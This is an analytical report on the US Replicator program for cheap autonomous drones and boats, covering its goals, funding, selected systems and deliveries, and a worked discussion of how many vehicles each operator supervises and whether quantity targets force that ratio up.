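# Replicator, mass drone targets and the number of vehicles per operator

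## What Replicator promised and what it delivered

Replicator is a US military program to acquire large numbers of cheap autonomous drones and boats quickly. The Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) launched it in August 2023 and aimed to field several thousand of these machines within two years. This was a quantity target, meaning a public goal to field a certain number of systems by a certain date. The Pentagon has since adopted much larger quantity targets.

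A target for the number of drones doesn't specify how many people will operate them. An operator is a person who directs or supervises vehicles in use, and one operator may handle a single drone or many. If a military buys vehicles much faster than it trains operators, either each operator takes on more vehicles or some vehicles sit in storage. A plan like Replicator might therefore commit the Pentagon to more vehicles per operator, even though nobody has announced this. To judge whether it does, it helps to know what Replicator was supposed to buy and what actually arrived, but the public record on both is sparse for a program with a budget of about a billion dollars.

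### The target and the money

Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator on 28 August 2023 at an industry conference in Washington. *DOD's Replicator Program* (Greenwalt, 2023), presented to a House subcommittee that October, quotes the goal of fielding "attritable autonomous systems at scale of multiple thousands, in multiple domains" within 18 to 24 months. Domains are the settings in which vehicles move: air, land, the surface of the sea, underwater and space. Attritable systems are cheap enough that a commander can accept losing them in use. They still need repairs and software upgrades, according to *Is Replicator Replicable?* (Haley, Harteveldt and Kessler, 2025), a Harvard study that draws on 29 interviews.

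Hicks justified Replicator as a way to help overcome "the PRC's biggest advantage, which is mass", meaning ships, missiles and people, as Defence Connect reported in *US officials detail 'Replicator' plan for attritable autonomous systems*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), spreading combat power across many inexpensive systems gives an enemy more to find and means that no single loss matters very much. The enemy may also have to use a costly interceptor missile against a cheap drone.

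The figure of "multiple thousands" came from what industry could build and what the budget allowed. *Move Fast and Scale*, an insiders' history that Hicks published in June 2026 with her former speechwriter Aaron Sherman, describes a small team that reviewed existing programs and prototypes to see whether enough nearly ready systems already had funding. That review shaped the wording of the goal. Before recommending a launch, the team also wanted to know whether the money could be found, how senior officials would oversee the work, and what the Pentagon would say in public. The list doesn't include crews, though this doesn't show that nobody thought about them, since the regional commands that would use the systems were responsible for working out how.

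In March 2024 Hicks put the cost at about $1 billion over two years, split roughly evenly between them. The Congressional Research Service breaks the first year's half down into a $300 million request to reprogram funds (move money that Congress had approved for something else) and $200 million in the 2024 appropriations. These two sums may overlap. According to Hicks and Sherman, Senate appropriators took the money that the Pentagon had offered up in its request and wrote it into the 2024 act, and the published figure of "more than $200,000,000" was deliberately lower than the real total. The Pentagon asked for another $500 million for 2025, but Congress passed no regular defense appropriation for that year.

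### What the Pentagon selected

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, coordinated the program, while the armed services did most of the buying. Selections came in two batches, called tranches. Hicks approved the first in December 2023 and announced part of it in May 2024. She approved the second that summer, and the details followed in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Announces Additional Replicator All-Domain Attritable Autonomous Capabilities* (2024), released on 14 November. Officials have confirmed the following main hardware.

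| System | Maker | What it is | Tranche |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 | AeroVironment | Loitering munition | First |
| Altius-600 | Anduril | Loitering munition for the Marine Corps | Second |
| Ghost-X | Anduril | Small reconnaissance drone for Army companies | Second |
| C-100 | Performance Drone Works | Small reconnaissance drone for Army companies | Second |
| Enterprise Test Vehicle | Four competing firms | Air Force prototype aircraft for trying out new components and weapons | Second |

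A loitering munition is a weapon that flies over an area, finds or receives a target, and destroys itself in striking it. A one-way attack drone, such as Iran's Shahed, also doesn't return, but its crew often sets the route before launch. At *Replicator and Beyond*, a Brookings Institution panel on 21 August 2025, Aditi Kumar, the DIU's deputy director for most of Replicator's run, spoke about a low-cost American drone reverse-engineered from the Shahed. She said her team had started work on it before the new administration declassified the program.

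When a weapon system has a human in the loop, a person must act before it engages a target. When it has a human on the loop, it can engage unless a person who is watching intervenes. In its November 2024 release, the Pentagon did not specify either arrangement for any of the systems it had picked.

The Pentagon kept much of the program secret. From the first tranche it named only the Switchblade, describing the rest in general terms as surface vessels, aerial drones and counter-drone systems. The second tranche included low-cost long-range strike systems and uncrewed vessels that it would not identify. The Pentagon reportedly also selected Anduril's Dive-LD, an underwater vehicle. Seven companies received contracts for software to coordinate the vehicles. A separate phase, Replicator 2, covers defenses against small drones. Its resources have belonged to a joint task force since August 2025.

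Hicks and Sherman wanted China to know that the systems were coming but not which ones. That secrecy makes the program hard to audit, and so does the way the Pentagon paid for it. In the second tranche, whoever nominated a piece of hardware generally had to find the money for it, and only the coordination software was exempt. Kumar said that some of the DIU's spending on autonomous systems fell under the Replicator label and some did not. An outsider counting Replicator vehicles would first have to decide which purchases to include.

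The selection of the Enterprise Test Vehicle looks odd given the August 2025 deadline. In November 2024 the Air Force and its four vendors still planned to spend "the next year" developing and demonstrating versions of it, which would take the work past the deadline. Yet the Pentagon said in the same release that the selected capabilities would be fielded on time. Either it had only a few early prototypes in mind or it was using "fielded" loosely.

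### How many arrived

People who argue about Replicator often count drones at different steps in the process of acquiring and fielding them. The Pentagon selects a system and signs a contract for some quantity, the maker delivers it, and a unit fields it. Fielding means at least that soldiers have the system and, on a stricter reading, that they also have the training and organization to use it. Haley and colleagues consider this last step the hardest bureaucratic hurdle, because the services must adjust doctrine, training, facilities and personnel before a new system is fully operational, however quickly they buy it.

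Hicks had promised to *field* multiple thousands of systems. The most informative public statement about the result is a count of deliveries from T.S. Allen, an Army officer who directed the first phase of Replicator at the DIU until early summer 2025. He told a Brookings Institution audience that by the time he left, his team had delivered "hundreds of drones to war fighters", and he stressed that these had gone to operational forces, not just to an exercise in Indiana. The team had put "thousands more on contract", which were still coming off the assembly line. He called this "a win and sort of mission accomplished".

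The Congressional Research Service report usually cited against Allen's verdict of success almost certainly relies on the same remark by Allen. Its January 2026 edition cites one former defense official for the statement that the Pentagon had fielded "only hundreds" of systems by summer 2025, and it links that sentence to the Brookings event. The report also changes the remark slightly. Allen spoke of deliveries up to his departure, while the report describes systems in the field by the deadline. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative*, a news report from September 2025, attributes the figure of hundreds to several current and former officials, but Allen is the only one it names as giving that figure.

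Defense secretary Pete Hegseth seemed to give a more positive account in written testimony to the House on 12 June 2025. In *FY26 Written Posture Statement*, Hegseth (2025) wrote that Replicator had made "enormous strides towards delivering and fielding multiple thousands of unmanned systems". This describes progress towards fielding thousands and is consistent with a few hundred deliveries. A week later, however, The Washington Times (2025) paraphrased him as claiming that the program "has fielded thousands". Later claims of the larger number may rest on this testimony, so their source is worth checking.

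Officials' repeated assurances that the program was "on track" do not help much either. Hicks used the phrase in August 2024, in remarks that the U.S. Department of Defense published, and again in January 2025. Haley and colleagues record that the DIU was still using it in August 2025, the month of the deadline. Allen had already left by then, with hundreds of drones delivered. If the DIU could still use the phrase at that point, it must have meant something like "the contracts are in place".

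"Multiple thousands" means at least two thousand, and "hundreds" presumably means fewer than one thousand. To meet the goal, more than a thousand systems would therefore have had to arrive between Allen's departure and the end of August, more than in the whole program up to then. This is conceivable with production lines running. On whether industry delivered enough by the deadline, Hicks and Sherman write "We cannot say for sure", and they add that the Pentagon may have reached the goal in the months since. The Pentagon could settle the matter with one figure, but it declined to give DefenseScoop any. It has also classified the exact target, and The Washington Times reported in November 2025 that even some executives with Replicator contracts never learned it.

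Allen's number still deserves some trust, because he was defending the program and had good reason to give the largest figure he could. Replicator probably missed its deadline by a wide margin if one counts systems in the hands of units, but may well have met it if one counts systems on order. Hicks had proposed the stricter kind of test when the venture capital firm a16z asked her how she would measure success. Her first criterion was whether the program met its goal in the thousands, across several domains, on time.

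Allen instead judged Replicator by whether it had given modern drones to units that had none. He said that one Army brigade, whose commander visited his office in May 2025, had no modern drones before Replicator. Afterwards it had Switchblades, Ghost-Xs and C-100s, which the commander counted among his most lethal weapons. Allen said many formations had gone "from zero to one", but he thought ground forces probably needed about ten times what Replicator had delivered.

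### Why it fell short

The best-known account of the causes is a Wall Street Journal investigation of 26 September 2025. According to a summary in the online magazine Responsible Statecraft, some of the systems were unreliable, and others were too expensive or too slow to build for the Pentagon to buy enough of them. Some were unfinished or existed only as a concept when officials chose them. The Pentagon also struggled to obtain software that could command large numbers of different drones together. DroneXL's *Pentagon AI Drone Program Faces Major Setbacks* (2025), a trade-press summary of the same investigation, also reports repeated failures in testing.

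Kumar does not really dispute the point about immature systems, but she described including them as a choice. Replicator put money into products that were ready to scale, such as the Switchblade, and also into novel ones, knowing that a new firm "may not get to hundreds or thousands in your time frame". The hope was that the factories would prove useful later. This is a respectable industrial policy, but it fits poorly with a two-year quantity target.

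The Washington Times talked to a dozen people for its November article and reported a longer list of explanations, many of them contradictory. Some in industry thought the existing acquisition rules made it impossible to get from contract to fielding in the time allowed. Others blamed the DIU for favoring newcomers whose products were still prototypes. Wildfires in California may have disrupted some production. One former official said that the Trump administration treated Replicator as "an extremely low priority" when it took over. Another said that the services cut back their purchases during the transition, so the DIU had to buy drones itself. Most of these people had a stake in who was blamed, and the newspaper granted some of them anonymity.

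The funding problems are easier to verify. Congress passed the 2024 defense budget six months late. For 2025 it left the Pentagon on a full-year continuing resolution, a stopgap that largely freezes spending at the previous year's amounts and purposes. Hicks and Sherman say they designed Replicator to work without special funds but assumed a functioning budget process. Haley and colleagues, whose interviews mostly predate the deadline, found that the services resisted most once they learned they would have to fund much of Replicator with money from their own programs. They also found that the Pentagon had too few test ranges suited to uncrewed systems, because it had built most of its ranges for crewed ones.

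None of these accounts lists a shortage of operators among the causes. *US military faces difficulties deploying AI-based weapons*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, comes closest. It summarizes the Journal's report as saying that the military struggled to understand how to use some of the systems in the field. That could involve staffing, but it could equally involve tactics or range. Haley and colleagues include personnel among the things the services must plan for. The Congressional Research Service raises the number of people needed to operate thousands of uncrewed systems as a question for Congress, alongside training and the possible effect on other units, but does not connect the question to the shortfall.

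This silence probably doesn't mean much. A program that had delivered hundreds of vehicles by its final summer would probably not have run out of people to operate them, even if several thousand would have been too many. Problems with manufacturing, money and software came first, so the staffing limit, if there was one, was never reached. Kumar's remarks do suggest that the DIU saw some difficulty on the user's side. She said that delivering thousands of pieces of hardware was "not that helpful" to a commander who had to orchestrate them all, and this was one reason the DIU spent so much of its effort on software.

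### The transfer to DAWG

By late September 2025 the DIU no longer ran Replicator. The Pentagon confirmed to The Washington Times in November that the whole portfolio had moved to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new organization within US Special Operations Command, the headquarters for the military's special forces.

Accounts differ on why Replicator was transferred. DroneXL, following the Journal, presents the move as an attempt to speed up a late program before a 2027 deadline. The Pentagon described it to DefenseScoop as a "successful transition" of proven capabilities to their users. Hicks and Sherman describe a handover at the end of the DIU's two-year effort, but note that the Journal gave delays as one reason. The program may have been both late and due for a handover. Several people told The Washington Times that Replicator was always going to leave the DIU, though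 nobody had settled where it would go. Some insiders feared that a special operations headquarters would keep the results to itself, when Replicator was supposed to show all the services how to buy quickly. Others thought special forces were its natural home because of their long record of trying out new equipment.

Replicator was chiefly meant to serve US forces in the Indo-Pacific. In December 2025 their commander, Admiral Samuel Paparo, said that the program was "very much alive" and that his command was exercising with it in secure spaces.

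## What an operator-to-vehicle ratio counts

People count the operator-to-vehicle ratio in several ways, and whether buying thousands of drones forces a military to give each operator more of them depends on which count is used. According to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a 2026 Economist article carried by The Straits Times, even the smallest drone can need up to six people "to control and maintain" unless it flies a pre-programmed path. The writer would like to flip that ratio so that one person controls many drones. But the figure of six includes maintainers, while the proposed ratio counts only the person in control. An army could put one soldier in control of ten drones and still need as many mechanics for each drone as before.

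### Vehicles per operator

Vehicles per operator (N) is the number of vehicles that one operator directs or supervises at the same time. A higher ratio means a larger N, so a soldier supervising five drones has a higher ratio than a soldier flying one.

The words "at the same time" exclude vehicles that an operator uses one after another. Someone who launches ten drones in a day, each after the previous one has landed or exploded, never has an N above one. "Directs or supervises" means the operator has the job of controlling or watching the vehicle and can still change what it does, either immediately or at a scheduled contact. An analyst who studies the video but can't redirect the drone isn't an operator, and neither is a soldier who loads the drone onto a catapult.

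For a whole unit, N is an average:

N = vehicles under supervision ÷ operators on duty

This average can fall below one. If a drone needs one person to fly it and another to aim its weapon, N is one half.

In September 2025 the Ukrainian firm Swarmer reportedly had its first success with a single operator controlling one scout drone and two bombers, so N was three. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian unit Lasar's Group assigns five bombers to one pilot, so N is five. Swarmer also says it has tested swarms of up to 25 drones, but N depends on how many people supervised each swarm. The U.S. Department of Defense described the coordination software in Replicator's second tranche as capable of coordinating "hundreds or thousands of unmanned assets", but this doesn't give N either, because it doesn't include the number of people supervising them.

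N also counts vehicles rather than commands. In January 2026 the Pentagon released a video in which several small attack drones, using software from the American company Auterion, hit targets in quick succession. The operator only had to select a target. Such software makes the job easier but doesn't lower N, because a person who can still call off six drones is supervising six drones, however few commands they give.

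### Three figures that look like N

A military can own many vehicles for each trained operator while N stays at one, since many of those vehicles will be in storage, under repair or waiting to replace losses. This is normal for attritable drones, as it is for ammunition. Because quantity targets and delivery counts measure ownership, the number of vehicles owned per operator is the figure most easily mistaken for N.

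In May 2024 the Navy set up Unmanned Surface Vessel Squadron 3 in California. According to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Stands Up New Unit to Run Small Drone Boats* (2024), the squadron was expected to operate a large fleet. Vice Admiral Brendan McLane said at the ceremony that the Navy was placing unmanned systems in the hands of 400 sailors, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. Dividing the number of boats by 400 would give the number owned per sailor, but not how many a sailor at a control station handles at once.

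People also confuse N with the number of support staff each vehicle needs. Uncrewed vehicles still depend on launch crews, mechanics and analysts. According to an essay on Navy drones reposted by the Alaska Veterans Museum, people treat "uncrewed" and "autonomous" as synonyms and so overlook the often very large staff who keep an uncrewed craft running. The number of support staff can grow even as each operator takes on more vehicles.

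Job titles don't help separate operators from maintainers. The Navy has created a job called robotics warfare specialist, and one of its chiefs, Christian Butler, said that sailors who hold it must be able "to operate the system you just fixed" (Sanders, 2025, *Where Robots Dare*). The Army plans a similar merger of the two roles (Defense One, 2025). Measuring N therefore requires looking at what people are doing at a given moment.

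Claims about saving manpower often treat a cut in operators as a cut in support staff too. Army Recognition's *U.S. LUCAS Drone Gets Shield AI Hivemind Control* says that putting a swarm under one operator reduces the manpower needed at the launch unit and permits larger attacks "without a proportional increase in trained crews". One operator may well replace several others, but fifty drones still need fifty launches, and the software that flies the drones doesn't load them onto their launchers.

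Finally, N differs from the number of targets per person who approves strikes. The approver may be an officer who controls no vehicles and decides on targets found by dozens of operators, each of whom may have an N of one. Conversely, an operator may supervise ten reconnaissance drones all day without anyone approving a strike. The number of targets per approver affects how much thought each strike receives, while N affects how closely anyone watches each vehicle.

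An invented drone company shows that the four figures can move in opposite directions. It starts with 12 trained operators and 24 drones, and on a typical day six operators fly one drone each. The table compares this starting point with two changes. In the first, new software lets each operator supervise four drones. In the second, the company receives 96 more drones but works the same way as before.

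| | At the start | With new software | With a large delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained operators | 12 | 18 | 12 |
| Drones owned | 24 | 27 | 120 |
| Operators on duty | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Drones in the air | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Support staff on duty | 12 | 36 | 12 |
| Officers approving strikes | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Targets approved in a day | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Vehicles per operator (N)** | **1** | **4** | **1** |
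| **Drones owned per trained operator** | **2** | **1.5** | **10** |
| **Support staff per drone in the air** | **2** | **3** | **2** |
| **Targets per approver** | **2** | **1** | **2** |

With the new software, the company puts twice as many drones in the air with half as many operators on duty. It also trains six more operators to allow shorter shifts but buys only three more drones. The extra flying produces more repairs and more video, so the support staff triples, and a cautious commander doubles the number of officers who approve strikes. N quadruples, yet drones owned per operator and targets per approver both fall. The company also needs more people on duty overall, rising from 21 for six drones in the air, or 3.5 per drone, to 45 for twelve, or 3.75 per drone.

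The large delivery has the reverse effect. The company now owns ten drones for each trained operator instead of two, but N is unchanged because the new drones stay in storage until the old ones crash. Someone who knew only the delivery figures might conclude that each operator now controls ten drones at once.

### What a person does with each kind of vehicle

The systems bought through Replicator differ greatly in when they need an operator. The Switchblade 600 needs one before launch, at the strike, and in practice for much of the time in between. The operator sets up the launch tube, usually in under ten minutes, and plans the mission on a touchscreen tablet, according to AeroVironment's *Switchblade600 Datasheet* (2024). The munition can then fly for more than 40 minutes. It sends back live video so the operator can identify a target, according to AeroVironment's product page, *Switchblade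 600*. The operator can steer it by hand or let it fly itself, as Seapower's *AeroVironment Unveils Improved Version of Switchblade One-Way Attack Drone* reported.

The maker's launch announcement, in ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020), specifies "a required man-in-the-loop arming sequence" to confirm the target before a strike. The operator can also cancel an attack and begin another. Keeping a human in the loop holds N at one for at least the final part of the flight. AeroVironment's *Switchblade 600 Block 2* (2025) likewise lists one munition with one control system as the newer version's standard load.

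At long range, the number of vehicles per operator can drop below one. According to EDR Magazine's *Switchblade 600, the new Medium Range Loitering Munition*, one operator's data link reaches about 40 kilometers, and handing the munition over to a second operator with another antenna can extend its reach to about 80. The unit then uses two operators for a single munition.

Block 2 adds software that detects and classifies vehicles, aircraft and ships, and the operator can guide the weapon by tapping a target on the tablet. This might shorten the search, but it raises N only if the same operator can keep another munition waiting in the meantime. The Block 2 data sheet lists the ability to call off an attack but doesn't mention the arming sequence or indicate that AeroVironment has removed it. If the company did remove it and left the operator only the power to cancel, the operator would be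 on the loop and could probably supervise more munitions.

The Switchblade also shows that N depends on the radio link. Newsmax, summarizing the Wall Street Journal's investigation of Replicator, reports that the munition has struggled against electronic warfare, which includes jamming. An operator who has lost contact with a drone for good is no longer supervising it, regardless of the unit's staffing plan.

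The Ghost-X and C-100 are small drones used mainly for reconnaissance. An operator watches the video and passes a target's position to whoever will strike it. The number of vehicles per operator (N) and the number of targets per approver therefore describe the work of different people, possibly in different units.

It is less clear how much flying the operator still does. Major General Clair Gill, the Army's senior aviator, said in October 2025 that the days were gone when a drone operator was "actually being a pilot" with hands on the sticks all the time. But Defense One reported alongside his remark that the Army was still looking for software that would let drones follow commands instead of needing someone to fly them, and for drones that didn't take a whole fire team, usually four soldiers, to launch. Gill was probably describing what the Army was working toward as much as what its soldiers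 already did. Even a drone that flies itself needs someone to watch its video if it is searching for targets, so N for these drones was presumably still about one.

The vessels bought under Replicator included the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot uncrewed boat, according to the Journal's investigation. *USVDIV-32 Advances Unmanned Operations With NATO During BALTOPS 2026* (Keenan, 2026) describes sailors checking the boats' systems at the pier and launching them for an exercise in which the boats played the enemy for allied ships. Sanders photographed specialists setting up a GARC control station during training in November 2024.

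A person seems to do much of the driving, despite the boat's name. DVIDS's *Leadership sees GARCs in action* (2024), a Navy photo caption, describes sailors watching a GARC cross San Diego Bay under remote control. The U.S. Navy's *Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC)* (2025), a fact file from that August, describes the service as still "experimenting" with the boats and still developing and demonstrating software to make them autonomous. None of these documents gives a figure for N, but they fit an N of about one better than a high one, though a 2024 photo caption is weak evidence about what crews do in 2026. People also have to step in when something breaks. Newsmax mentions an uncrewed boat that went out of control after its rudder malfunctioned, although it doesn't identify the model.

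The GARC has no strike to control in its reconnaissance role. An earlier Navy craft, also called GARC, could carry a weapon that a person controlled remotely, according to the U.S. Navy's *Navy, Coast Guard test unmanned rescue craft*. If one sailor steered such a boat while another aimed its gun, N would again be one half.

Underwater vehicles spend long periods out of contact because radio waves barely penetrate seawater. The one Replicator reportedly bought is the Dive-LD, but a smaller vehicle, the Sandshark, illustrates the usual pattern. The crew gives it a plan before launch, which it carries out alone while submerged. When it surfaces, it can receive new commands and exchange data through its antenna, according to StrategyPage's *Surface Forces*.

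An underwater vehicle that surfaces only at intervals still counts towards N between contacts, because its operator can change the plan the next time it surfaces. If an operator has six such vehicles and each surfaces for ten minutes every six hours, N is six, but the operator is in contact for only one hour in six if the vehicles take turns. A high N can therefore be easy to manage when the vehicles need little attention. N doesn't measure how much attention they need or how many one person can handle.

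StrategyPage also mentions that the Navy has planned one-way missions for the Sandshark. If the vehicle never surfaces for orders on such a mission, it has no operator once it leaves. The best-known American weapon that may work like this is an aircraft, the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System (LUCAS), apparently the Shahed copy Kumar described at Brookings. US forces first used it in combat against Iran in the operation that began on 28 February 2026.

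CENTCOM, the US military command for the region, says in its release *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East* (2025) that a crew can launch LUCAS from a catapult, with a rocket or from a vehicle. It is less clear what, if anything, the crew does after that. Defence Industry Europe's *Historic first* places LUCAS in a family of simple drones with a pre-programmed flight path, which would leave nothing for anyone to do after launch. CENTCOM describes LUCAS as "designed to operate autonomously", which could mean a preset route or something far more sophisticated.

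At least some of these drones appear to have a link to a person. The Aviationist's *U.S. Establishes Task Force to Employ One-Way-Attack Drones in Middle East* (2025) describes what appears to be a satellite antenna in official photos and, on some of the drones, what looks like a camera turret. A weapon that only flew to fixed coordinates would have little need for either. Mishra (2026), in *What is LUCAS?*, cites an American official who called the drones capable of "autonomous coordination" in swarms and said that human operators remain in the decision-making loop. The reported remarks don't specify whether those operators can intervene during the flight or only decide before it.

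In May 2026 the Pentagon's research and engineering office chose Shield AI to add autonomy software called Hivemind to LUCAS, Newdick (2026) reported in *U.S. Military's Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Is Getting Hivemind Swarming Capability*. Army Recognition describes drones that reroute themselves and coordinate an attack in real time, with one operator for the whole swarm. The table gives LUCAS two rows because the same airframe could fly a preset route with no operator or share one operator with many others.

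| System | Before launch | In flight | At the strike | Likely N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 | Operator sets up the tube and plans the mission | Operator watches video and steers, or lets it fly itself | Operator confirms the target, arms the weapon and can cancel | 1, or ½ with a handover |
| Small reconnaissance drone | Soldiers prepare and launch it | Operator flies or directs it and watches video | No strike; someone passes on the target's position | About 1 |
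| GARC boat | Sailors check it and set up a control station | Operator steers remotely; autonomy still in development in 2025 | No strike in its reconnaissance role | About 1, on thin evidence |
| Underwater vehicle | Crew gives it a plan | Nobody while submerged; operator can send orders when it surfaces | Depends on the payload | Could be several |
| LUCAS on a preset route | Crew sets the target and route, then launches | Nobody | Nobody | Disputable |
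| LUCAS with Hivemind | Crew plans and launches the group | One operator supervises the swarm | Operator's exact role not public | Could be many |

### Weapons that need nobody after launch

Suppose a crew launches fifty LUCAS drones on preset routes and nobody can redirect or recall them. Fifty vehicles divided by zero operators is undefined, so the formula doesn't determine whether N is enormous or nonexistent.

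One could reasonably call the number of vehicles per operator enormous. The less attention a drone needs, the more of them one person can handle, and there is no limit if they need none. This description also partly fits the launch, which put fifty weapons in the air without fifty pilots.

But this answer makes the claim that mass requires higher ratios almost impossible to disprove. N rises if the military gives each operator twenty drones to supervise, and it rises further if the military buys drones that need no supervision. Any way of using more weapons without more operators would confirm the claim, even if nobody's job changed. By the same logic, an artillery shell has an infinite N, although gunners don't supervise shells.

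The alternative is to say that a weapon nobody can influence after launch has no N, which follows from the definition because nobody directs or supervises it. But this makes the general claim false. Suppose a force with 100 operators wants to use 3,000 drones at once. If every drone needs supervision, N has to be 30. If 2,900 of them follow preset routes, the 100 operators can supervise one each, and N is one. The claim is true only for supervised vehicles, where using more at the same time without more operators on duty requires a higher N.

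It is better to treat these weapons as having no N, so that N remains a measure of supervision. But this can make human control seem much closer than it is. In the force of 3,000 drones, moving 2,900 to preset routes cuts N from 30 to one, although nobody is watching those 2,900. Anyone who quotes N for a mixed force should also give the share of vehicles that nobody supervises, which here is about 97 percent.

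If an upgrade like Hivemind gives fifty LUCAS drones on preset routes new software and a link to one operator, they go from having no N to an N of fifty. A person can now intervene where nobody could before, even though the new ratio may look like a sharp reduction in human control. But software that reroutes the drones also makes it harder for the people who launched them to know where they will go. One can't tell from N alone which of these effects matters more.

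With preset routes, people do their work in the hours before launch, when someone must choose a target and a route for each drone and someone must approve the plan. If one officer approves all fifty targets, the number of targets per approver is fifty, even though N doesn't exist. One could call this a human in the loop, since a person acted before the weapons engaged, but there is a long gap between the decision and its effect. The target-practice version of LUCAS can fly for six hours, according to its maker, though The Aviationist cautions that the deployed version may differ. A truck can drive a long way in six hours, so preset routes suit runways and buildings far better than moving targets.

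This limits how far a military can rely on preset weapons instead of raising N. To hit moving targets, it needs either a person who can redirect the weapon or software that can find the target. A person who supervises a single drone for a six-hour flight spends most of a shift on one $35,000 weapon. Fifty such flights would take 300 operator-hours at an N of one, and six at an N of fifty.

The Switchblade, the small reconnaissance drones and the GARC that Replicator bought appear to need a person during use, so the narrower claim applies to them. Some of the second tranche's secret long-range strike systems may fly preset routes. Without the number of each type, an outsider can't tell how many of Replicator's "multiple thousands" of vehicles would have needed an operator during use.

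## The argument that a quantity target requires more vehicles per operator

For vehicles that do need an operator, the case that a quantity target pushes N up without anyone announcing it rests on four premises:

1. The target requires a certain number of systems, F, by a certain date.
2. The military intends to use many of them at the same time.
3. It can't increase its trained operators in proportion.
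4. Each vehicle in use needs some of an operator's attention.

If all four are true, the military will have more vehicles in use for each operator on duty, so N must rise, unless some of the vehicles stay in storage.

The premises, though, don't specify how many vehicles "many" means or how far the number of operators lags behind. Both affect how hard it is to choose between more vehicles per operator and idle vehicles, so it helps to put numbers on them before arguing about the premises.

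### How many operators a target needs

Multiplying F by the share in use gives the number of vehicles in use at one time. Dividing that by N gives the operators on duty, and multiplying by the number of shifts in a day gives the total:

Operators needed = shifts × share in use × F ÷ N

These figures are illustrative, since the Pentagon has published neither its exact target nor the share of vehicles it would use at once. Suppose F is 3,000 vehicles, a third of them are in use at any time, and operators work in three shifts. With one vehicle per operator (N = 1), 1,000 operators are on duty at a time and the force needs 3,000 in all. It needs 300 if N is 10, and 30 if N is 100.

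| Use of 3,000 vehicles | Operators at N = 1 | Operators at N = 10 | Operators at N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third at once, three shifts | 3,000 | 300 | 30 |
| A third at once, one shift | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 5% at once, three shifts | 450 | 45 | 5 |

The bottom row shows that the target alone does not require a higher N. With 450 operators, 150 of them on duty at a time, a military could buy all 3,000 vehicles, use 150 at once and have one operator for each vehicle in use. It would have to raise N only if it then wanted a third of the vehicles, or 1,000, in use at once and still had 450 operators. N would then have to be nearly seven.

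Having a third of the vehicles in use at any time, with three shifts of operators, isn't realistic for every kind of vehicle. A Switchblade flies for about 40 minutes, so a force that kept 1,000 in the air would use up all 3,000 in about two hours, long before a second shift came on duty. At one vehicle per operator, it would need 1,000 operators rather than 3,000. Three shifts make more sense for boats and reconnaissance drones, which come back and can be used again.

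### Objections to the premises

A buyer can reach a large number by including things that need no operator. At the October 2023 hearing on Replicator (transcribed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Can It Work?*, 2024), Greenwalt imagined thousands of cheap "sensors, weapons, communications nodes, and targets". By targets he presumably meant decoys. David Berger, a former commandant of the Marine Corps, said at the Brookings Institution panel that deception takes numbers, because an enemy can't tell which car matters if 17 leave at once. A decoy boat on a fixed course counts towards F just as a Switchblade does, but it needs no supervision.

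This lowers the F in the formula, but probably not close to zero. Most of the hardware officials have named seems to need a person during use, and the deadline favored such hardware. Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Scaling the Future* that the program's simple public metric and short timeframe meant it had to show quick successes. The products ready to buy in quantity, such as the Switchblade, were ones that soldiers operate individually. A target can also fail, as Replicator's probably did, but a plan's requirements are what would have to happen for it to work.

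The premise about simultaneous use is easier to doubt, because militaries often buy drones in bulk to replace losses. In his written testimony for the same hearing, *Obstacles and Opportunities for Transformative Change* (2023), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security cites an estimate that Ukraine was losing 10,000 drones a month. That is a rate of loss, and it doesn't show how many were flying at once. If, for illustration, Ukraine had fired 10,000 one-way drones a month, or about 333 a day, evenly around the clock, and each had flown for 40 minutes, an average of only nine would have been in the air. Real launches come in bursts, but the number in the air could rise many times over and still be far below 10,000. At this rate a stock of 3,000 would last nine days, and nobody would need to supervise more than one drone at a time.

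Bryan Clark, a defense analyst at the Hudson Institute think tank, told the House Armed Services Committee that Ukraine owed its success to how it organized and sequenced its operations, rather than to overwhelming the Russians with numbers. Some of the 3,000 would also never reach the front, because training bases need systems too. Berger said at the Brookings Institution that a buyer has to count those systems and should sometimes supply the bases first.

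But Replicator's planners had in mind a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Admiral Paparo has spoken of turning the Taiwan Strait into a "hellscape" of uncrewed systems if China tried it. In written answers to the House Armed Services Committee, Clark explained why such a defense would need several kinds of vehicle together. An invader could sweep undersea vehicles like mines and shoot surface vehicles with guns, while small aircraft alone would do little damage to large troop ships. Together they could slow the fleet and force it to switch on defenses that would make it easier for American missiles to find. This only works if the vehicles arrive at about the same time. Kahn gives a more general reason to use many vehicles at once. With cheap systems, the resilience of the whole swarm matters more than the survival of any one vehicle, and a swarm can absorb losses only if it has plenty of vehicles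 in action.

A monthly average from Ukraine is therefore the wrong measure for Taiwan, where the peak matters. The height of that peak is much less clear. The Nation (2024) describes American strategists who favor self-directed swarms of scores or even hundreds of vehicles. A swarm of 150 is 5 percent of 3,000, the case in which 450 operators were enough. Launching the vehicles may also be a tighter limit than supervising them. Greenwalt told the House Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon should already be working on how to deliver the drones, perhaps from patrol planes or cargo aircraft. If the Pentagon had launchers for only 200 at a time, a shortage of operators might never become apparent.

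The supply of operators seems unlikely to be an absolute limit at Replicator's scale. The United States has roughly 1.3 million people on active duty, and 3,000 operators would be about 0.2 percent of them. A military that badly wanted one operator per vehicle could surely find that many people.

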